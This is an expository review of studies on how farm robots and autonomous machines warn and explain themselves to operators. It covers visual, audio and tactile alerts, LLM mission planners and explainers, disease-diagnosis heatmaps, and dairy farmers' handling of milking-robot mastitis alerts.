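The Manitoba researchers also disagree about how noisy the edge of a field is, which matters because designers ranked the field edge as the best place to supervise from. Edet counts it among the places with tractor sound, while Ezeagba treats it as quiet. Both recommend visual-tactile warnings there, but for opposite reasons. The noise will depend on where the operator stands and what else is running.

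### A low tank, from noticing to acting

Suppose an operator's wristband buzzes because the sprayer's tank is getting low. The operator notices immediately but knows only that something has happened. A red T on the screen shows that the problem is the tank. The operator still has to decide whether to refill right now, at the end of the current pass or within the next half hour. Stopping too early wastes time, and stopping too late leaves part of the field unsprayed.

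Ezeagba's second study tested these later steps with two new groups of 25 people, aged 18 to 35. This time each warning used a single sense. The letters N, B and T stood for the nozzle, boom and tank. The visual warning showed the letter in colour, while the sound and vibration warnings gave it in Morse code, as long and short tones or vibrations.

The first group chose from six conditions, such as "tank level low" or "tank level normal". The second group had to distinguish three levels of urgency for each part, which made nine options. The screen showed urgency as yellow, orange or red, and the other warnings used different pitches or rates of vibration.

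| | Sight | Sound | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct condition | 145 of 150 (97%) | 130 of 150 (87%) | 114 of 150 (76%) |
| Correct fault and urgency | 201 of 225 (89%) | 139 of 225 (62%) | 113 of 225 (50%) |
| Average time to judge urgency | 7.0 seconds | 10.8 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
| Preferred by the first group | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Preferred by the second group | 84% | 4% | 12% |

Accuracy differed significantly between the three types of warning in both groups. Participants also responded significantly faster to the visual warning than to the other two, whose response times did not differ significantly. Like Nunoo's, the accuracy test treats one person's repeated answers as if they came from different people, but the differences are large enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion.

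The conclusion is harder to interpret because the visual warning had a big advantage. Most people can read a T, but few know Morse code. T is one long signal, N is a long and a short, and B is a long and three shorts, so someone busy with an internet search could easily lose count. Participants also had to remember which pitch meant "urgent", while orange and red already partly convey urgency. The experiment shows that people struggle with coded tones and vibrations after brief training, but a voice saying "tank low" might have worked as well as the letter, so the result doesn't show that sound is a poor way to explain a fault.

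The urgency test is also easier than predicting a problem. Participants matched a colour to a sentence they had been given, and did not have to work out when the tank would run dry. The mildest tank option said that the level had fallen to 25% and advised refilling within 30 minutes. That advice is only safe if a full tank lasts at least two hours. If a sprayer empties its tank in one hour, a quarter of a tank lasts 15 minutes, so an operator who correctly chose this option and followed it could still run out. A real interface would have to calculate the remaining time from the tank level and the flow rate.

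A little evidence from other robots suggests that people need help with this last step. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, found very few studies that compare ways of signalling a robot's failure. In one, inexperienced people used either a phone app or a set of lights and buttons to look after robots while doing another task. With the app, they were better at identifying solutions and dividing their time sensibly. In another, a robot used light and sound to ask bystanders for help. People took the sound to mean that the robot needed help and the light to show how urgently.

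### People with and without farming experience

Ezeagba's third study tested the two pairs again and measured all four steps. It used an interface from the Technical University of Dresden that showed two cultivators and a planter, with tractor noise throughout. Each warning combined a coloured text message with Morse code, given either as sounds from the seat or as vibrations from a strap around the waist. The study used nine warnings with each pair.

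The 25 participants without farming experience were 28 years old on average. The other five were working farmers, all men, with an average age of 40. Few farmers could travel to the laboratory during the study.

| | No farming experience, visual-tactile | No farming experience, visual-auditory | Farmers, visual-tactile | Farmers, visual-auditory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movement | 1.45 s | 1.17 s | Not analysed | Not analysed |
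| Button press | 6.02 s | 5.30 s | 5.49 s | 5.05 s |
| Correct condition | 89.8% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 88.9% |
| Time to choose condition | 4.74 s | 4.61 s | 5.80 s | 5.73 s |
| Correct urgency | 95.6% | 94.2% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Time to choose urgency | 6.18 s | 5.68 s | 6.64 s | 6.37 s |
| Usability score, 0 to 100 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 80.8 | 79.8 |

Only two differences in this table are statistically significant. People without farming experience looked at the visual-auditory warning sooner (p = 0.004) and pressed the button sooner (p = 0.002). The farmers also pressed sooner with sound, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.550), and five farmers are too few to show whether they differ from the others. The table omits their eye movements because only three of them could do without glasses, which interfere with the camera.

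The abstract of Ezeagba's article calls the farmers' 86.7% "significantly lower", but gives a p-value of 0.147, which is not significant. The five farmers got 39 of 45 answers right with sound and 42 of 45 with vibration, and a difference of three answers is too small to justify giving farmers a different warning from everyone else.

The evidence on preferences is similarly weak. Three of the five farmers (60%) preferred vibration, while 60% of the participants without farming experience preferred sound. The usability scores come from a 16-item questionnaire, not the System Usability Scale, and differ by about one point between the two warnings in each group.

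Ezeagba also reports that accuracy and usability scores were perfectly correlated, and gives the same correlations for both groups, to two decimal places, on every measure. Real data from 25 people and from five others would be very unlikely to match this closely, so these correlations are best ignored.

Existing data may allow a better comparison of farmers and non-farmers than one based on five farmers. Ezeagba's earlier experiments included 34 people with farming experience, but the thesis reports their results together with everyone else's. Their results could be analysed separately, although most of the 34 were probably young and used to screens.

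The studies now disagree about whether to add sound or vibration:

| Study | Background | Faster warning | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edet and Mann | Tractor noise | Visual-tactile | Yes |
| Edet and Mann | Quiet or office noise | Visual-tactile | No |
| Ezeagba's first | Quiet | Visual-tactile, by 0.03 s | Reported as yes |
| Ezeagba's first | Tractor noise | Visual-tactile, by 0.04 s | No |
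| Ezeagba's third, no farming experience | Tractor noise | Visual-auditory, by 0.72 s | Yes |
| Ezeagba's third, farmers | Tractor noise | Visual-auditory, by 0.44 s | No |

The equipment may explain some of this. In Ezeagba's first experiment, the motor sat on the wrist and vibrated about 180 times a second, a rate chosen because skin is very sensitive to it. In the third, the strap went around the waist and vibrated 28 to 64 times a second, which may have been harder to feel. If so, the results depend more on the particular motors and speakers than on touch and hearing in general. A manufacturer would have to test its own wristband or buzzer on people wearing work clothes and sitting on a seat that is already shaking.

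### Spoken messages from a fleet of robots

A spoken warning can name the fault without using a code or making the operator look up from other work. Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell (2022), in *Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots*, tested this with 13 people from a university who were, on average, fairly familiar with robots. Each participant solved word-search puzzles while five simulated robots drove up and down crop rows.

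The robots broke down 15 times in each run. A robot might hit the crop, meet an obstacle it could drive around, or get completely stuck. The participant said which robot to fix, heard what was wrong with it and answered with one of three commands, such as "navigate around". Everyone tried four versions in random order:

- Sounds with a learned meaning, called earcons. A siren meant the red robot and a splash the blue one, and one, two or three coin noises gave the type of failure.
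- Short phrases, such as "Error at red".
- Full sentences, such as "There is an error at the red robot".
- No sound, so that participants had to keep looking up at the screen.

| | Phrases | Earcons | Sentences | No sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find and fix errors (1 to 7) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Felt successful (1 to 7) | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Overwhelming (1 to 7) | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
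| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Puzzle words found per minute | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

Participants rated phrases significantly better than earcons and sentences on all three questions. A strict correction for six comparisons would leave only two significant, but the rankings also favor phrases. The silent version came last on everything. The number of puzzle words did not differ significantly (p = 0.78), so the study shows that people liked the phrases but does not show that they got more done with them.

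The spoken sentences annoyed people because they took seconds longer to convey the same fact. Participants often answered before the voice had finished, then had to repeat themselves because the system had not registered the command. They had to look up the meanings of the earcons in a list at first, but remembered them after a few failures. This result is more encouraging for coded sounds than Ezeagba's, perhaps because a splash is easier to remember than a Morse letter.

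Kamboj and colleagues identify poor literacy as a major barrier for farmers who might use robots, and speech could help those who speak English but read it badly. In their simulation, a participant could deal with an entire breakdown without reading anything. Ezeagba's participants, however, had to choose between long written sentences, and the letters N, B and T make sense only to someone who knows the English names of the parts.

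Someone who speaks little English would gain much less. One of the phrases was "Untraversable obstacle", which is harder to understand than most written warnings. The speech recognition also made more errors with people whose first language was not English. Seasonal workers would need phrases recorded in their own language, in everyday words like "Red robot stuck", and large coloured buttons would be safer than speech for answering. These changes follow from the problems in the study, but Kamboj and colleagues did not test them. Their participants also included no farmers, and they ran the experiment in a quiet room, where nobody had to hear a phrase over an engine.

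### Where the studies agree

The experiments support putting the details of a fault on the screen. Letters and colours worked far better than coded tones or vibrations. In Ezeagba's third study, everyone had a written message, and whether a sound or a vibration came with it made no significant difference to their understanding. People probably got the meaning from the message and needed the sound or vibration only to make them look.

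The experiments also support adding a signal for people who are looking elsewhere. The warning people responded to fastest in Edet and Mann's experiment used two senses, and Kamboj's participants liked the silent version least. Every group that compared sound and vibration was divided over which was better, so it is sensible to offer both and let operators choose after trying them in their workplace.

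Whichever type of warning operators choose, it should be easy to remember. A single buzz that means "look at the screen" is easier to learn than nine buzzes with different meanings. When operators can't look at the screen, a few spoken words are better than a code or a full sentence.

To warn of a low tank, a designer could combine a buzz or tone with a picture of the tank and the words "Tank low. Refill after this row." The instruction has to suit the amount of liquid left and the length of the row.

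## Prototypes that explain decisions in plain language

Designers have to write messages such as "Tank low. Refill after this row" in advance, but operators may have questions they didn't anticipate, such as why the weeding robot skipped row 12 and whether it will go back. Several research groups now use large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to answer such questions and to turn a farmer's request into a plan for the machine.

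Before ChatGPT, *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) described a chat window where people supervising underwater vehicles could ask why a vehicle was spiralling down, or why it was not doing something they expected. To prepare the answers, an expert watched videos of missions and explained the vehicle's behaviour out loud. The team turned these explanations into a decision tree, which the software compared with the current state of the mission. Each answer carried a confidence label of high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%).

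That software filled in prepared sentences, so it could pick the wrong reason but could not invent one. It also could not answer questions outside the tree. A language model can respond to almost any question, but it may make up the answer.

### The Wageningen project

Wageningen University & Research's *Robots grow sugar beets after consulting the farmer* describes the Dutch university's plan to let farmers talk to all their field robots through one assistant. Each brand currently has its own app. In the article's imagined example, a farmer asks the assistant when it will rain and discusses whether to irrigate. Later he tells it to send his tractors to another field, where they spread fertiliser and stay six metres from the ditch. The assistant alerts him if a robot breaks down.

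The assistant was still a plan in 2025. The article does not explain how it would turn speech into machine instructions, and it reports no user test. About fifty farmers in a related programme are trying out robots, not the assistant. Ard Nieuwenhuizen, one of the researchers, expected such conversations to be possible within five years.

Paul van Zoggel, who manages the university's precision agriculture programme, gives an example of a confirmation in which the farmer asks for fertiliser and the assistant replies, "Are you sure? Because it's about to rain." The reason is useful because it gives the farmer something to check. Operators who get only "Are you sure?" before every job will soon say yes out of habit, as they may with false obstacle alerts.

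The article doesn't list which requests need confirmation. A sensible rule would be to ask before doing anything the farmer can't undo, such as spraying or spreading, but not before answering a question about the weather. The assistant should also repeat the field, product and dose in case it misheard.

*AgriLoop Combines Multimodal AI with Spatial Perception and Robotics* (Winter, 2026) describes a German-Taiwanese project on greenhouse robots. According to All About Industries, plant experts will be able to use everyday language to instruct the robots and ask them about the plants' condition. Nieuwe Oogst's *John Deere test AI-assistent voor bedrijfsdata* (2026) reports that Deere is testing an assistant with a small group of US farmers, who can ask it about their farm and machine data.

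### From a sentence to a machine instruction

Duong (2026), in *IVG-UAV*, built the whole chain for a simulated fruit-picking drone. A request such as "Take ripe fruits from three trees" goes through five steps:

1. Speech recognition software writes the request down.
2. A language model works out what vague words such as "nearest" or "all" refer to.
3. The same model checks the request against the current situation, for example whether the trees are available.
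4. A second language model writes a list of actions: take off, fly to tree 1, harvest, fly to tree 2, and so on.
5. Conventional software plans a route around obstacles and flies the drone.

Three of ten spoken commands failed at the first step, once because the software misidentified the language and twice because it misinterpreted the pronunciation. Another command produced an invalid plan. The drone reached the right trees for the remaining six, but its camera software detected only 23 of the 41 ripe fruits there.

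Two other teams tested typed requests. In *Leveraging LLMs for Mission Planning in Precision Agriculture* (2025), Zuzuárregui and Carpin used GPT-4o to plan measurements and photographs for a wheeled robot in a pistachio orchard. They later added automatic checks, which they tested in simulation in *As You Wish* (2026). In *Towards Human-Robot Interaction in Agriculture Using Large Language Models*, Rathy, Brandal and Khaksar, working in Norway, simulated a maize-field robot that speaks a summary of its plan.

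| Study | Task | Successful plans | Farmers involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2025 | 11 orchard missions | 5 of 5 without spatial reasoning, 1 of 6 with it | None |
| Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026 | 14 missions, five attempts each | 63 of 70 | People from two farms supplied some of the missions |
| Rathy and colleagues | Driving in a triangle, five attempts for each of four prompt styles | From 1 of 5 to 5 of 5 | None |
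| Duong | 10 spoken harvesting commands | 6 of 10 | None |

Some failures came from wording. GPT-4o handled missions that contained five nested "if" conditions, but it misread a request to "take 2 pictures of nearby trees". The researchers wanted one picture of each of two trees, but the model planned two pictures of one tree, so they had to rephrase the request. A farmer wouldn't know that the wording mattered, but would probably spot the mistake on a map that marked one tree with "2 pictures".

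Other failures were spatial. GPT-4o could not trace the four corners of the orchard. When the researchers asked it to sample as many trees as possible within 100 metres, it chose trees spanning about 17 metres, and they counted this as technically correct. The 2026 system traced the corners in all five attempts, but sampled from the north, centre and east as requested in only two of five. It had a newer model, a better description of the field and the added checks, any of which could explain the improvement. Developers have since released stronger models, so these failure rates probably overstate the problem today.

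The Norwegian result shows that a robot's behaviour can depend heavily on text the operator never sees. Every version received the same request to drive in a triangle, but the developers' hidden instructions to the model, known as the prompt, differed. When the prompt included worked examples, such as driving in a square, the robot often turned 90 degrees at the corners instead of 120. An operator could therefore give the same command before and after a software update and get different behaviour.

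### Checking the plan before the robot moves

*As You Wish* uses one language model to write the plan and another to write a separate, formal statement of what the user asked for. The two models work from the same request but don't see each other's work. Suppose the user wants the robot to go to the northernmost tree and take its temperature, then measure carbon dioxide if the reading is below 30 °C and take a thermal picture otherwise. In slightly simplified form, the second model writes:

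go to tree ∧ X(take temperature ∧ X((below 30 °C ∧ X measure CO₂) ∨ (30 °C or more ∧ X take picture)))

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and X means "in the next step". Software then generates example missions that satisfy the formula, such as "go to tree, take temperature, low, measure CO₂". A third model, from a different company, checks whether these examples match the original request. If they do, a conventional verification program searches every path the plan allows for one that breaks the formula.

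A person could do the third model's job of judging a short list of actions, although the experiments did not test this. The job would suit a low-skill operator well because it takes no knowledge of logic or robotics. Without a person, a request that all three models misread in the same way can still pass.

Farm workers and managers at two vegetable farms supplied roughly 50 missions. Zuzuárregui and Carpin selected missions the robot could do and report results for four, all of which succeeded on every attempt. These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about the missions they left out. The farmers' missions were simpler than the researchers' own, had no "if" conditions, and left more details unstated.

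One farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The software had the field's boundaries but did not flag the problem. The four successes include a mission with a 300-foot row on a two-acre plot. This is very probably the same mission, since a field of 285 by 275 feet covers 1.8 acres. If so, the plan passed the checks with the right actions in the right order, but it would have taken the robot out of the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin acknowledge that the system needs rules that apply to every mission. Comparing the row with the field takes simple arithmetic, and the result is easy to explain with a message such as "Your field is 285 feet long. How long should the row be?"

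Robots that follow directions step by step have similar trouble with mistaken requests. *IMAC-AgriVLN* (2026) gave several farm navigation systems instructions containing mistakes, and all did noticeably worse. Adding a step to detect and correct the mistakes raised one system's success rate only from 10% to 14%.

In *SHRIMP* (2026), which is not about farming, people do more of the checking. Users describe a task in ordinary language, see it broken into small steps, change the steps and watch a simulation before the robot starts. In a user study, people felt more in control and found the system more transparent when they could edit the steps. On a farm, it would also be worth counting how many bad plans people caught.

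### Asking a robot what it is doing

An operator may not be able to ask a robot anything once it has left for the far end of the orchard. *One For All* (2025) extends the California planner to other kinds of robot. The system plans the whole mission in advance and assumes the user will get no feedback during the mission, because the test site has a connection only at certain points.

Where there is a network connection, an operator can question the robot during the job. Argenziano, Umili and colleagues developed a system that allows this for robots that harvest table grapes (*Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning*, 2025). Conventional planning software decides what the robot does. GPT-4o receives the operator's question along with the plan and writes the answer.

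The researchers asked 30 questions each about the present, past and future, and measured two things:

- soundness = true facts in the answer ÷ all facts in the answer
- completeness = true facts in the answer ÷ all true facts in the plan

Suppose five statements are true, including that the robot is in row 1 and that its box is full. An answer that contains three of them and one false statement has a soundness of 75% (three of four) and a completeness of 60% (three of five).

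| Question | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing now? | 99% | 67% |
| What did you do so far? | 96% | 80% |
| What are you going to do next? | 88% | 58% |

The answers were least reliable about the future, which is what a supervisor most needs to know about in time to act. About one in eight of the facts stated in those answers was false, even though the model was given the plan and the researchers had decided uncertain outcomes beforehand, such as whether the grapes would be ripe. Accuracy also fell for events further away in time.

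Argenziano and colleagues consider the lower completeness reasonable because a good answer leaves out unimportant details. This holds if the answer omits details such as the robot's exact position in the row, but an operator needs to know when the robot's box is full and it is waiting for help.

These percentages measure how well the statements match the plan, which may differ from what happened in the vineyard. If the gripper drops a bunch of grapes and no sensor registers it, "I have harvested the bunch" could still count as true. Seven expert farmers also tried the system in a simulator. The researchers say this session confirmed the results but give no figures, and they leave a proper user study to future work.

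The best evidence that running narration helps people find faults comes from a study of a household robot. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes software that turns the robot's sensor data into written narration. Participants watched four failures from a task in which the robot put a cup in a sink, then typed when and why each failure happened. They were faster and more accurate with the narration than with video, with video plus sensor data, or with the same screen without the narration. Because they reviewed the failures afterwards, the study supports narration for an operator who returns to a stopped machine and wants to know what went wrong, but it doesn't show that people would keep reading while the machine works.

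### Heatmaps and bar charts

Software can also explain a decision with a picture or a chart. For images, designers often use a heatmap, which colours the parts of a photograph that most influenced the result. For numbers, they often use SHAP or LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input mattered, and usually show the estimates as bars.

SHAP shares out a prediction among its inputs. Take an invented model that predicts the risk of disease in a vineyard from leaf wetness and temperature:

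| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither reading | 10% |
| Leaf wetness only | 40% |
| Temperature only | 20% |
| Both readings | 70% |

Leaf wetness adds 30 percentage points if it is included before temperature (40 − 10) and 50 if it is included after (70 − 20), so SHAP assigns it the average, 40. Temperature adds 10 or 30, which averages 20. The chart shows a long bar for wetness and a shorter one for temperature, and the two factors together account for the rise from 10% to 70%.

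LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the same case, a little drier or a little warmer, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Its bars show how the prediction responds to small changes to this case. For a photograph, LIME hides patches of the image to test which of them change the diagnosis.

A non-expert can catch a wrong input if the chart shows the sensor reading as well as its importance. Suppose the wetness sensor is stuck on "wet". The SHAP chart shows a long bar for wetness, just as it would if the leaves were wet, so a grower has no reason to doubt it. If the bar's label reads "Leaves wet for 14 hours", a grower who walked past dry vines at noon will notice the error. Judging whether 14 wet hours should count for 40 points, however, takes knowledge of plant disease that many operators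 don't have.

A heatmap has a similar weakness. It may highlight the right brown spot even when the software misdiagnoses it, so a wrong diagnosis can seem convincing.

### Nine agronomists and a wrong diagnosis

In *Design Principles for Explainable AI in Smart Farming*, Sequeira (2025) tested an interface for diagnosing plant disease, developed with a winegrowers' association in Palmela, Portugal. The nine participants were agronomy professionals, not growers. They averaged about seven years of experience in the field and rated their technical skills highly. Each uploaded photographs of leaves and received a diagnosis alone, with a heatmap, or with a picture of a similar earlier case. Some of the diagnoses were deliberately wrong.

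| | Diagnosis only | Heatmap | Similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.89 | 3.98 |
| Mental effort (1 to 9) | 2.78 | 2.89 | 2.56 |
| First choice | 0 people | 2 people | 7 people |
| Rejected the wrong diagnosis | 0% | 0% | 33% |

People were somewhat more confident with the heatmap than with no explanation, but nobody caught the error with it. One participant mistook it for a temperature map. With nine participants, the differences in the scores could be due to chance, but the pattern is worrying because an explanation that raises confidence without helping people find mistakes is worse than no explanation.

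The similar case did better, but Sequeira gives only the percentage, 33%. That means three people out of nine if everyone saw a wrong diagnosis with a similar case, but only one out of three if each person saw a wrong diagnosis in just one version. Either way, most of the professionals who saw a wrong diagnosis with a similar case accepted it.

A beginner would probably find the similar case the easiest of the three to use, since comparing two leaves takes no reading or knowledge of software, though telling one brown spot from another is harder. Nobody in this study tried adding a second picture, of the disease people most often confuse with the first, but it might help because the operator would then choose between two pictures instead of approving one match.

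The participants also designed their own versions of the screen. Five proposed a chat assistant, and several wanted advice on treatment. "The disease has been identified, now what are we going to do?" one asked. They preferred to form their own opinion first and use the software for a second opinion. This is a good habit, but it assumes that the user can form an opinion.

*A Tool Combining Explainability and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Trust* (Berg, 2024) describes a Dutch trial of a tool that explains AI to farmers and presents its benefits. Participants in a focus group reported more trust and a better understanding. They wanted a balance between simple and complete explanations, much as the German dairy farmers differed over detail. It is hard to credit the explanations for the increase in trust, because promoting AI's benefits may be enough to raise it. The Portuguese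 test is more informative because it included wrong answers.

### Voice and local languages

Speech could make these systems usable for operators who read little or don't read the interface's language. Farmer.Chat, a chatbot from the non-profit organisation Digital Green, lets small-scale farmers in Africa and India ask farming questions by voice in local languages. It is evidence that people with little digital training will talk to a language model about their work. But Farmer.Chat gives advice and does not run machines. A farmer who gets an odd answer can ignore it or ask again, but if a tractor's speech recognition mistakes "field two" for "field ten", the tractor may start spraying the wrong field before the operator can correct it.

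Research on robots is at an earlier stage. Amayo, Mukuddem and colleagues (2026) tested a system that a field robot uses to map the objects around it and how they relate to each other. They present this as groundwork for giving farm robots instructions in African languages, since a robot must identify which tree is "the one beside the gate" before it can act on that phrase in any language.

All three of Duong's failed voice commands involved language or pronunciation. Speech recognition also made more errors with non-native speakers in the Illinois experiment on audio alerts. Reading the request back in the operator's own language would help the operator catch some of these errors. Showing the chosen field on a map would help catch more, and it also works for operators whose language the software handles badly.

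### Explanations an operator can check

The main objection to all these systems is that a fluent explanation may be false, or may persuade people without helping them understand, and the evidence so far supports both worries. The grape robot's answers about the future contained false statements. The agronomists reported slightly more confidence on average with the heatmap than without an explanation, but it did not help any of them reject a wrong diagnosis. Van Zoggel warns that the Wageningen assistant will make up answers unless the researchers base it on enough scientific knowledge.

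Better knowledge helps answer questions about potatoes or nitrogen rules, but it doesn't explain why a particular machine stopped this morning. That explanation should include what the machine measured. WUR describes a hoeing machine that counts the crop plants ahead of it and behind it, and signals the farmer if the numbers don't match. A screen could show "50 plants before the hoe, 44 after". The farmer could check this by walking back and counting, without knowing anything about cameras or AI, but couldn't check a friendlier message like "I stopped to protect your crop".

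The numbers in an explanation have to come straight from the sensors. If a language model writes the whole sentence, it can misquote a reading as easily as it can invent a reason for the machine's decision. It is safer to let the model choose the wording and have conventional software insert the reading and the time it was taken.

The explanation should also include only what the machine's data can support. A sprayer with one flow meter can detect that the flow has fallen from 6 to 4 litres a minute, but not whether the cause is a blocked nozzle, a dirty filter or a leak. A language model will readily generate an explanation that names one of these causes anyway. An accurate message would be "Flow has dropped from 6 to 4 litres a minute. The cause is unknown. Check the filter first, then the nozzles." Unlike a "medium confidence" label, this gives a beginner specific checks to make.

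Chiyah Garcia and colleagues heard informally from users that words expressing uncertainty, such as "likely", may reduce confidence in the system, and suggested that they may not suit high-risk work. But when a farm machine can't identify the cause of a problem, lower confidence is appropriate. The greater risk is that an operator who sees "cause unknown" every day will stop reading the message, so it should appear only when there is something to check.

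Quoting a reading does not help if the sensor is wrong, as with the leaf sensor that had stuck on "wet". The hoeing machine compares two counts, so a fault in one will usually show up as a mismatch. Where a machine has only one sensor for something important, the screen could ask the operator to check the reading: "The sensor reports wet leaves. Are they wet?"

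## Autonomous machines in daily use on farms

An on-screen prompt to check whether the leaves are really wet only helps if the operator goes and looks. Milking robots have flagged cows for dairy farmers to check every day for years, and studies find that the farmers leave most of these cows unchecked, often for sensible reasons. Driverless tractors have a much shorter record, but reports from one Kentucky farm describe the operator's working day in some detail.

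### How often a milking robot's warning is right

In conventional milking, a person first squirts out a little milk and checks it for flakes, clots or wateriness. These are signs of clinical mastitis, an udder infection with visible effects. When a robot does the milking, nobody sees the milk, so sensors measure indirect signs, such as a change in the milk's colour or in how well it conducts electricity. The software puts cows with suspicious readings on a warning list, and the farmer decides which of them to examine.

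Sensitivity and specificity measure how good such a list is. Sensitivity is the percentage of sick cows that the system flags, and specificity is the percentage of healthy cows that it does not flag (UW–Madison Extension, *Managing Mastitis in Automatic Milking Systems*). *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis* (Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) reports both for four makes of robot on 114 Bavarian farms. Technicians examined about 7,000 cows, found clinical mastitis in 239 (3.4%) and compared the results with the robots' lists.

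| Make | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged cows that had clinical mastitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLaval | 61% | 89% | about 19% |
| GEA | 76% | 79% | about 11% |
| Lely | 78% | 86% | about 18% |
| Lemmer-Fullwood | 68% | 92% | about 18% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and the number of sick cows in each group. Overall, about five in six flagged cows did not have clinical mastitis, because healthy cows far outnumber sick ones, just as empty scenes outnumber scenes with obstacles. No make reached the researchers' minimum specificity of 99%. At that level, Lely's list would have included about 20 healthy cows instead of about 276, and three quarters of the cows on it would have been sick.

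The table does not reliably show which robot is best. Only 37 of the Lemmer-Fullwood cows had clinical mastitis, so that system's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 82%. The figures also depend on the threshold for flagging a cow. Sensitivity ranged from 31% to 78% across the lists and thresholds that Bausewein and colleagues tested, so a farmer who chooses a shorter list may miss many more cases.

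Calling the other alerts false is also a little harsh, because healthy-looking cows were more likely to be on the list if their milk had a high somatic cell count in both of the last two monthly tests. Such counts are a sign of subclinical mastitis, an infection without visible effects. A farmer who examines such a cow by eye finds normal milk and concludes that the robot was wrong. The list could prevent some of these misunderstandings with a short instruction, such as "Milk may look normal. Use a test."

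### What farmers do with the list

*Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* (2013) describes a project by Klaske Buma, then a veterinary student, on seven Dutch farms with Lely automatic milking systems (AMS). On each of five visits, the farmer answered questions about that day's alerts. The milk of every flagged cow was then examined, whether or not the farmer had already checked it.

The farmers had checked 15 of the 421 alerts on the lists. Ten of those 15 were cases of clinical mastitis, whereas 15 alerts picked at random would have included one or two. But the lists contained 39 clinical cases, so the farmers had not yet found the other 29 (74%).

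One reason they gave for skipping a cow was that she had been on the list before. The results show that this habit has both benefits and drawbacks.

| What the examination found | New alerts | Repeated alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical mastitis | 30 (13%) | 9 (5%) |
| Subclinical mastitis | 47 (21%) | 81 (42%) |
| No mastitis | 150 (66%) | 104 (54%) |
| Total | 227 | 194 |

A repeated alert was about a third as likely as a new one to mean clinical mastitis, so it makes sense for a farmer with little time to check the new ones first. But a farmer who ignored all the repeated alerts would miss nearly a quarter of the clinical cases. Repeated alerts were also more likely than new ones to reflect some kind of infection.

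Farmers also skipped cows when there were no flakes on the milk filter, when the cow's yield had not changed, or when they had no time. Checking everything would have meant examining about 12 cows a day on each farm, with roughly 11 checks for every clinical case. The seven farms were all near one village, and the robots are now old. It is also unclear how much harm the delay did, since some infections clear up by themselves and farmers may have found others a few days later.

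*Survey on dairy farmers' management practices* (Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2023) found similar habits reported by 47 Bavarian farmers who had taken part in the detection study and completed the survey. Most (68%) checked the alert list twice a day, as official guidance recommends, and the typical farmer spent five minutes a day on it. But 42% went to a newly flagged cow only after four or more warnings in a row, and 57% no longer checked cows that kept triggering alerts without showing visible signs.

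Nearly half of these farmers thought there were too many false alerts, yet 68% were satisfied with how well the robot detected mastitis. These opinions are compatible because missed cases are harder to notice than false alerts. A farmer who checks the cow after an alert can see that it was false, but learns of a missed case only by finding it some other way. Most farmers therefore have little evidence about whether they can trust the robot when it flags nothing.

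In the survey, farmers who felt less confident with the lists reported spending more time on the software and on examining udders, so their lack of confidence seems to have made them slower rather than careless. Almost three in ten disagreed that the manufacturer had instructed them well.

### Alerts that farmers believe and still ignore

False alarms are only part of the explanation. *On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* (2020) followed four Kentucky dairy farms for a year. Each of the 1,171 cows wore a leg tag and a collar, and the software issued an alert when a cow's steps, lying time or eating time fell at least 30% below her ten-day average. The farmers received the same kind of daily list as farmers with milking robots, though the study was not about robots.

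*Producer perception of precision dairy monitoring technology health alerts*, by Eckelkamp and Bewley, covers 24,012 alerts. Farmers believed 55% of them, doubted 8%, and left many unassessed. They went to look at the cow in only 21% of cases. When they didn't, it was sometimes because the change seemed too small to matter or nobody had time, and sometimes because the weather had changed or the cow had just had her hooves trimmed.

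An alert that a cow has been lying down less may be accurate but give the farmer nothing to act on. It supports perception, the first level of Endsley's model of situation awareness, but the farmer still has to work out what the change means. An alert list that accounted for the weather and the hoof trimmer's visit could drop some alerts and explain others.

As the year went on, the farmers became more likely to ignore alerts completely. They were more likely to check alerts on days with 20 or fewer, during the working week, and when the cow had calved recently. It would make sense to keep the alert list short and put recently calved cows at the top, although the study did not test a shorter list. Days with many alerts may also differ from quieter days in other ways.

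In Eckelkamp and Bewley's figures, one farm checked the cow after 2% of its alerts, and the other three did so after 7%, 28% and 44%. All four used the same tags and the same 30% rule, so the alerts alone cannot explain a gap of more than twentyfold. Staffing, training, herd health and the manager's habits might explain it, but an observational study of four farms cannot separate their effects. Comparisons between makes of robot have a similar problem, because each make comes with its own sensors, software, dealer and training.

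These results differ greatly from those in the laboratory, where even Nunoo's beginners identified most faults correctly. Participants there responded with a click, whereas a dairy farmer has to walk to the barn, find the cow and examine her udder, perhaps 12 times a day and in the middle of other work. The laboratory experiments measured whether people notice and understand a fault, but the farm studies suggest that operators often do both and then decide that the walk isn't worth it. The farm studies also show habits, such as waiting for a fourth warning, that could not develop in a ten-minute experiment.

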